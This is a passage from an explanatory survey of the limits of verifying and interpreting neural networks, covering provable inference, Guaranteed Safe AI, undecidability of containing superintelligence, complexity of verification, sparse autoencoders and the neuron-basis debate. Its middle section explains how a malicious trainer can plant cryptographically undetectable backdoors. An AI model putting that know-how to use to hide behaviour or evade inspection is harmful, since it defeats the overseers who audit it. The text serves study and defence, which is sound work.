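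Training does not produce contracts like this. Each layer of a large language model passes on thousands of numbers for every token, and any later layer may use any of them. A verifier can always compute intervals for these numbers, but in the two-neuron network intervals were already too loose after one layer. A tighter contract would have to describe which combinations of the numbers can occur, and it might be almost as complicated as the network. Daggitt and colleagues treat even their small networks as indivisible because a network's internal numbers have no readable meaning from which to build a proof. Repairs are harder too, because changing a weight to fix one failure may alter the model's behaviour on many other inputs.

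The Claude project also benefited from a specification that is nearly the same for every program. Claude could presumably prove that the software running a language model never crashes, because that software is ordinary code. But the proof would apply to any weights of the same size, so it could not show whether a model is honest or deceptive.

### Proving which model answered

Other proofs do depend on the exact weights, but they establish which model produced a reply. A user who sends a prompt to a company's server normally can't tell this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, lets a provider prove that no such substitution took place.

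The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that ties the provider to those weights. It then sends each reply with a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that the reply came from running the committed weights on the prompt. The user can check this proof without repeating the computation or seeing the weights.

Earlier systems were too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that they took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times as much computation as producing the reply alone, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. But Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that it can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion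 weights, at 110 tokens a second on a single graphics chip.

FlashProve can handle a far larger model than the verifiers in the competition because it proves a fact about one run, in which every neuron has one value, while a verifier has to cover every value that each neuron could have. *NANOZK*, another system, makes a separate proof for each layer. These proofs combine without loss because the output of one layer is a definite list of numbers and the next proof starts from exactly that list. If each proof had to cover a set of possible outputs instead, each layer's bound would add some slack.

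A valid FlashProve proof shows that the committed model produced a particular output, even if that output is a lie. It doesn't show what the model will do with the next prompt. But if someone managed to certify a set of weights, users would still need to know that a reply came from those weights, and FlashProve could show that.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods to powerful AI systems and their effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

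- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm never happens. It also doesn't have to be about the weights. The verifier could check each plan an AI system proposes and allow only those it can prove safe, much as the limiter checks each request to the pump. This avoids verifying a huge network, but each plan must be simple enough, and its effects predictable enough, for the verifier to prove it safe.

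Critics object that the proof can only be as good as the world model and the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that models of the physical world, especially of living things and people, are too incomplete to support strong guarantees about an AI system's effects. For instance, a proof that a chemical is harmless would need an accurate model of the human body. Specifications have similar gaps, because the people writing them have to anticipate which effects will matter.

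One reply is that the world model does not have to make exact predictions and can instead allow for a range of possibilities, as the car proof does with the wind. This is reasonable, but wider ranges make guarantees harder to prove. If the wind speed can change by 1.5 per step instead of 1, the limit on the car's distance from the centre rises from 3 to 3.5, which is past the edge of the road. The guarantee would then hold only if the network stayed within 0.75 of its target formula instead of 1.25. If the world model allowed for everything that people might do with an AI system's advice, a verifier might not be able to prove any useful advice safe.

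Another reply is to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a safe fallback, as in the design Zheng and colleagues recommend. This helps most when such a fallback exists and there is time to use it. A slow car can usually stop, but an agent that has already sent a misleading email can't take it back.

Supporters can also point out that every safety method relies on some picture of the world and of what counts as harm. Testers choose which situations to try and which outputs to count as failures, often without writing down their assumptions. A formal world model at least states its assumptions, so other people can check them for mistakes. I think this is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but written assumptions can still be wrong.

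The framework's three parts have developed unevenly. The proofs for 123 libraries show that AI can now do much of the verifier's work when the specification is precise and the system being modelled is a computer. For systems that act in the physical world, Zheng and colleagues still list writing specifications and making world models accurate among the open research problems. They expect AI to help draft both, but they would have its drafts checked independently. A proof checker can't detect when a valid proof rests on a false assumption about the world.

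The framework is therefore most practical for actions whose effects engineers can describe exactly. To prove that an agent never deletes a file outside a given folder, for example, they need only a model of the file system, which is itself software. Proving that the agent never misleads its user would require a model of what the user will come to believe, and no existing model is accurate enough.

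## Limits set by computability, complexity and cryptography

Even with a precise specification and an accurate model of the world, someone has to prove that the system meets the specification. Several theorems in computer science limit how well any method of checking programs can work, and some researchers cite them to argue that nobody can verify AI systems. How much the theorems rule out depends on whether the method must work for every program or only for one the developers have chosen.

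### Rice's theorem and containment

Rice's theorem, from 1951, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A behavioural property depends only on what the program does when it runs, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Ever printing the password is one example.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever prints the password. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T with its output hidden and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if T stops. The checker could therefore determine whether T stops, for every T, and no algorithm can do that. The same argument works for other properties.

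In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this argument to AI. They describe a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people, so deciding whether it is harmful means deciding whether T stops. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They define containing such a machine as stopping it when it would cause harm and letting it run otherwise, and conclude that no algorithm can do this.

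That definition requires a checker that never approves a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. A cautious checker can refuse to run anything it can't prove harmless. It would refuse the program in the proof, which has no practical use. Rice's theorem implies only that a checker that never approves a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones. The filter that blocks an agent's email commands works this way, blocking harmless emails along with harmful ones.

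The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with tiny Turing machines that have two symbols and five states. When they wrote, about 40 of these machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases and checked the proof in the Rocq proof assistant. No general method could do this for machines of every size, and the difficulty increases quickly. The longest-running five-state machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps, whereas the six-state record in 2010 was already over 10³⁶⁵³⁴.

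A general-purpose programming language allows programs that nobody can verify, but developers can restrict themselves to programs they can verify. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would still be beyond formal verification, because it would be written in such a language and respond to the whole world. But the 239 test programs that Claude verified also came from general-purpose languages, and those proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes.

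### Systems that always stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an *arbitrary* AI system always meets a specification, and proposes building systems for which the question is decidable.

A forward pass through a fixed network is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so if the input has L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying such a network, but exhaustive checking is of little practical help. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ cases as a tractable limit, while a one-megabit memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

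Agents bring back the original problem because they call the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They say this makes the agent's other properties decidable, though it doesn't make the agent safe.

The program must always stop, and its inputs must also have a size limit. Without that limit, a program could take any number n, run T for n steps, and print the password only if T has stopped by then. This program always stops, but some n makes it print the password exactly when T eventually stops, so checking for such an n means solving the halting problem.

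Melo and colleagues also suggest a second program that replaces any output it rejects with a safe default, as the limiter on the pump does. This works only if the second program can detect bad outputs, and a misleading answer is much harder to detect than an excessive dose.

### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

A property can be decidable and still take too long to decide. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have fast algorithms. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not one can find a solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, which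 would mean that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying networks of neurons that output max(0, total input) is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether any input in a stated range violates the specification. A single forward pass is enough to confirm that a given input does, but finding such an input is hard.

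The usual way to prove such a result is to show that a network can encode a logic puzzle such as 3-SAT. Each variable in 3-SAT is true or false, and each clause joins three terms with "or", as in "x or y or not z". The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes each clause with four neurons. Let a, b and c be the values of its three terms, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not z" is 1 − z. After multiplying his version by three to avoid fractions, the clause's score is:

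score = 2·max(0, a − ½) + 2·max(0, b − ½) + 2·max(0, c − ½) − max(0, a + b + c − 1)

| Terms | First three neurons | Fourth neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None true | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two true | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three true | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All equal to ½ | 0 | ½ | −½ |

Each clause scores 1 if true and 0 if false. The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, but Soltanalian proves that rounding them all to 0 or 1 never lowers the total score. The network's highest possible output is therefore the largest number of clauses that can be true together. For a puzzle with 100 clauses, the specification "the output never exceeds 99" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier that worked on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly, so P would equal NP.

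*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even if the specification covers only a tiny region of inputs, such as small changes to one photograph. Accepting loose bounds does not generally help either, because estimating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

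### Hard networks and trained networks

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some networks, but these may be networks that nobody would train. 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large instances that come from real hardware and software. Researchers have likewise used verifiers to prove properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

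Soltanalian showed that exact verification of his hard networks remains hard after random noise is added to every weight, assuming that NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms. With noise of about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1, the correct answer changes less than 0.04% of the time. The difficulty therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which training would be unlikely to produce. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and neither result determines whether a particular language model has a usable proof.

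A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, which a verifier can check one at a time. With d inputs and n neurons in each of h hidden layers, there are at most roughly nʰᵈ pieces. Having few inputs lowers this limit, but it can still be very large. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so their limit is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹.

Froese and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could confine the explosive growth to d, the number of inputs, so that doubling a network's size would multiply the work by no more for five inputs than for two. They proved that verification is "W[1]-hard" with respect to d, which means that such an algorithm would also give one for many problems that have no known algorithm of this kind. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also proved the sharper result that checking the pieces one by one is essentially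 the best possible method.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which implies only that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), ignoring a constant in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n eventually shrinks towards zero, so the time falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. The fraction shrinks very slowly, and is still about 0.97 for a million variables. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm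 for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis separately. Both refutations have proofs checked in Lean.

This running time is far from polynomial, so P versus NP is still open. Verification is still NP-complete, because that result does not depend on ETH.

The claim that checking pieces one by one is essentially optimal has lost its support, and so has a similar bound from Froese and colleagues on how the work grows with the number of layers. Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences, so these bounds may still be true. The W[1]-hardness result still holds, but it is evidence of difficulty only if the problems on that long list are hard. ETH implied that they were, so its failure removes one reason to believe this. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, assumes their hardness instead and recovers some of the bounds that had depended on ETH.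 For verification, that assumption still implies that the power of n must increase with d, but it does not determine how fast.

None of this makes networks easier to verify in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers people already use. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the speed-up carries over only to problems that can be turned into 3-SAT without adding many variables. A network's weighted sums take many variables to encode, so the speed-up offers no obvious gain for verification even in theory.

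The refutation weakens confidence in limits of this kind. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), William Gasarch notes that AI overturned three of his favourite hardness assumptions in one month. About two years earlier, he had written that the main evidence for them was that many people had looked for better algorithms and failed. He thinks P ≠ NP has stronger support, because a fast algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. But P ≠ NP is also unproved, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general computation as far beyond current techniques. Rice's theorem, by contrast, does not depend on any unproved assumption.

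### How hard it is to find a circuit

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that accounts for some behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search in simple layered networks. Many are intractable, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output. Several remain intractable even when the network or the circuit is small in some respect, and some have no fast approximate method. These results depend on P ≠ NP and related assumptions rather than on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

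The two-neuron network shows why the search is difficult. When both inputs are on, removing either neuron changes the output, so each looks essential, but removing both restores the original output of 0. The smallest circuit that reproduces this output therefore contains no neurons, and a search that removed one neuron at a time and stopped when the output changed would miss it. Checking every subset of neurons would find it, but a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets.

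More modest questions are tractable. For example, a researcher can quickly find a circuit that reproduces an output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The researcher removes neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restores the last one. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary and may work only for the input the researcher tested. Checking that a circuit matches the network on every input is a verification problem, with the same difficulties.

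These are worst-case results too, and a certificate doesn't need the smallest circuit. Still, they mean a researcher who has found one neat circuit can't assume it is the only one or the simplest.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Despite worst-case theorems, the networks people actually have could be easy to check. Cryptography can rule this out for some networks, because an adversary can deliberately produce ones that are hard to check.

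Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays someone to train a classifier. The malicious trainer plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only someone with a secret key can trigger. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

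Their first theorem covers any model but assumes that the inspector can only run it. If secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor such that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The refutation of ETH does not rule out such signatures, because their security requires only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time.

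The second theorem is more important for certifying a model from its parts, because the inspector sees everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to a narrow family of networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output weights. The malicious trainer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, yet no efficient inspection can find the backdoor.

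For one type of network in this family, the theorem assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. This problem is hard if certain long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Many practical encryption systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure to run faster. An attack that exploits this structure, even on a quantum computer, would not by itself refute the assumption, which rests on general lattices. For a type closer to ordinary networks, whose neurons compute max(0, total), the theorem instead assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

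These backdoors also affect honest trainers. An efficient method that examines finished models from this family and never certifies one with a backdoor must also refuse almost all the clean ones, because otherwise it could tell the two apart. An honest trainer would need to offer other evidence, such as proof that the random numbers were drawn fairly.

Nobody has proved a similar theorem for the complete weights of a language model trained in the usual way. The second theorem also requires a malicious trainer, so it doesn't suggest that ordinary training hides behaviour this well by accident. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less control, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted this way are not cryptographic.

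A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. To illustrate the basic idea, suppose the correct answer f is linear in arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, and the model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. A user who wants f(x) can pick r at random, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is a random input, so each answer is wrong at most 1% of the time. The result is therefore right at least 98% of the time, even if x itself is the trigger.

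This defence works without access to the weights, but it requires the correct answers to different questions to be related in a known way. Questions in English have no comparable rule that would let a user disguise a prompt as random text and recover the right reply.

### Weak emergence and short proofs

The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, comes closer than Rice's theorem to a precise version of Bedau's idea that people can derive some properties only by simulation. It implies that some computations of T steps have no substantially faster replacement that works for every input, which makes one form of computational irreducibility exact. Rice's theorem doesn't match Bedau's idea because even running a program may never settle whether it will print a particular password.

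Most of the length of a network's certificate, though, comes from covering all the inputs. If a network violates its specification, the offending input is a short proof of the violation, but a network that meets its specification may have no short proof that it does. If every such network had one, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most researchers think the two classes differ. If they do, then for any proof system and any fixed power of the network's size, some networks meet their specifications but have no proof shorter than that power.

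Properties that have no short proof are the closest counterpart to "no shortcut from parts to whole". The weights determine such a property and anyone can check it on a single input, but every proof that covers all inputs is extremely long. Better AI would not help, because there is no short proof to find. As with weak emergence, nobody knows how to show that a given trained model has such a property. The no-coincidence conjecture reflects the hope that surprising regularities in a network do have short explanations.

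Undetectable backdoors are different because a short proof of the behaviour exists, consisting of the trigger and one forward pass. Bedau's definition of weak emergence depends only on which derivations exist, so the backdoor is not weakly emergent. The person who planted the backdoor has the trigger, but an inspector without it can't find the backdoor even with access to every weight.

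## Finding the parts of a trained network

Most trained networks contain no deliberately hidden backdoor, so researchers can hope to find recognisable structure in the weights. The architecture determines which layer each neuron belongs to, but the network's file doesn't specify which neurons work together or whether a neuron is a useful unit, so researchers have to identify the parts themselves and can get them wrong.

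Suppose two neurons have activations (output values on a given input) of p = a + b and q = a − b, where a is high when a text is in French and b is high when it is angry. Each neuron responds to both properties. But (p + q)/2 equals a and (p − q)/2 equals b, so a researcher who looks at these combinations instead of the neurons finds one property in each. Both descriptions are exact and have two parts. A researcher who prefers the combinations is claiming that later layers use French and anger separately, which an experiment could disprove.

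In interpretability research, a feature is a pattern of activity that stands for one thing, such as a or b here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that features describe activations in isolation, but explaining behaviour requires circuits, which describe how components affect one another.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

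Two neurons can store three features if their activations can be negative, as they can in many current models. For example, feature A could set the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), with the contributions adding when several features are active. A later layer can detect a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero.

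| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The later layer detects a feature at full strength if it is active alone, and at half strength if one other feature is also active. If all three are active, they cancel and the layer detects nothing. Superposition therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. A test on ordinary text might never include the combination that fails, but an attacker could look for it.

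A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, the neurons for French and anger are polysemantic even though there are as many neurons as features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others, one where the network represents features non-linearly and one where it represents combinations without separate features for their elements.

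If features are in superposition, researchers need a way to separate them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes in the activations at one place in the model, say a list x of 4,000 numbers. It turns them into a much longer list f, say 64,000 numbers, of which nearly all are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, E·x + b)

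rebuilt x = D·f + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each number in f is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's pattern of activity. Training adjusts all these values, over a large sample of text, to make the following total as small as possible:

(squared distance between x and rebuilt x) + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

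The distance is small when the reconstruction is accurate, and the sum is small when few features are active. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two. They usually also fix the length of each column of D so that the autoencoder can't reduce the sum by making f smaller and D larger. Researchers or an AI model then name each feature based on the texts on which it is most active.

The reconstruction always leaves something out, and some of the error is systematic. Suppose a single feature is active with strength s, and the autoencoder has learned its pattern exactly. The total is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. Some newer versions keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead, which avoids the shrinkage but still discards the weak ones. The model's later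 layers use the real x, including whatever the autoencoder discarded, so a proof about the rebuilt x guarantees nothing about the model unless it also bounds the discarded part's effect.

The features also depend on the length researchers choose for f, which Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes as a "knob" for resolution. A short list gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a longer one reveals subtler properties. Because the autoencoder learns from a sample of text, it may have no feature for a trigger phrase missing from that sample.

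### The dispute over neurons

An advantage of neurons over features is that nobody has to train another network to find them. Neurons are also where the calculation becomes nonlinear, because the network applies max(0, total), or a similar function, to each neuron's total input separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

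Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the early examples that convinced the field that superposition occurs. He now blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mostly on the network's architecture and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. He also thinks the cat-and-car neuron had a simpler explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he concluded that it detects a V shape found in both cats and cars.

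For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

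These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. He regards this as one job that grew. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the percentages also depend on whether weak activations matter. He warns against treating the 90% as a precise measurement.

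Looking at what a neuron adds to the output can show that it has a single job even when it responds to things that seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

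*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measures how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

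The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over tokens. The loss could rise by that much on every token, or stay the same on 99% of them and almost quadruple on the remaining 1%. The difference may not matter for describing how the model usually works, but the 1% could be the only part that matters for certifying that it never does something.

The result also came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each needed to keep per token for the same 2.9% rise. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

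| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Someone explaining a 500-token reply from the largest Gemma model would have to account for about 143 million neuron activations, many of them from the same neurons.

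inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% (320 out of 4,096) leaves out an expert that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues did not touch. Counting it, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons compete for places in a single ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before sending them to experts. It isn't known whether this happens in the model that Goodfire tested.

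Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, which is enough to make neurons worth using. They also traced circuits directly through the neurons.

Several interpretability researchers thought Cammarata's essay claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts is an interpretability researcher himself, and he wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were multiplying fast. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda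 of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture.

Potts's remark predates the companion paper, which supported the hunch with measurements, at least for one model. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron does is a small part of knowing how the network works. For example, changing the output weight of −2 in the two-neuron network changes its answers, even though both neurons do the same thing as before. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

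Neurons can be useful before anyone answers that question. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Increasing or decreasing their contributions steered a model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and tests using them suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods examined hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. The large laboratories increasingly want tools like these. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to take whole models apart, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and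 colleagues, 2025) and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) respectively.

### Parts that compensate for one another

To find out what a component contributes, researchers often remove it, usually by setting its activation to zero, and see how the output changes. This can give the wrong answer when other components make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A network of two neurons can do it:

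a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − a)

output = a + b

| Removed, with x = 1 | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose neuron b outputs zero on every input while neuron a works normally, but b takes over if a is removed. The weights of b stay the same, and it starts to contribute only because removing a changes b's input. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, and one who only recorded activations would conclude that b does nothing.

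Removing a component from a real network can also leave its behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the name "hydra effect" to McGrath and colleagues (2023) and classes the effect as overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons. Redundant pathways could explain this, but the fact could also depend on many small contributions.

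Experiments can also make a component look more important than it is. If researchers overwrite some activations with values from another run, they may switch on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and then credit the behaviour to it.

The safety risk is that developers remove the component that seems to produce a harmful behaviour, test the model, and leave a backup that becomes active in some situation they didn't test. Removing components in groups helps, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size. A set of 300 neurons contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. A proof can avoid this search if it bounds each component's effect for *every* value the other components can take, as interval bounds do, but the bounds may be too loose to be useful.

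### Several explanations for one network

Even a researcher who could test every group might find more than one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the same function as the two-neuron network.

They first looked for circuits that still gave the right answers with every other neuron and connection removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that consistently fitted the activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

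A different method starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for it in the network. Researchers choose a mapping that assigns parts of the network to the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activation of one part from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does for every such swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for coarse-graining, which requires that running a system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then running the summary. Causal abstraction also requires the match to hold under interventions. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 mappings in total under which one or the other matched perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

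The two-neuron network shows how this can happen. We count any output above ½ as 1 and any other output as 0. In one algorithm, h1 stands for "at least one input is on", h2 stands for "both are on", and the output is 1 if the first is true and the second false. If we run the network on (1, 0) but copy in the value of h2 from a run on (1, 1), the output is 1 − 2 = −1. This counts as 0, which matches the algorithm. The outputs also match for all the other swaps.

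In a rival algorithm, the hidden layer already contains the answer and the output only copies it. The pair (h1, h2) stands for 1 when it is (1, 0), and for 0 when it is (0, 0) or (2, 1). Copying both neurons' values from another run always gives that run's answer, so this algorithm also passes the test. The same interpretation works on the raw inputs. If the pair (x, y) stands for 1 when exactly one input is on, then copying both inputs from another run gives that run's answer, and the network seems to have computed XOR before doing any arithmetic.

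In that last case, the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then finding that a network matches an algorithm is poor evidence that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Sutter and colleagues (2025) found causal abstraction could produce explanations even for networks with random weights.

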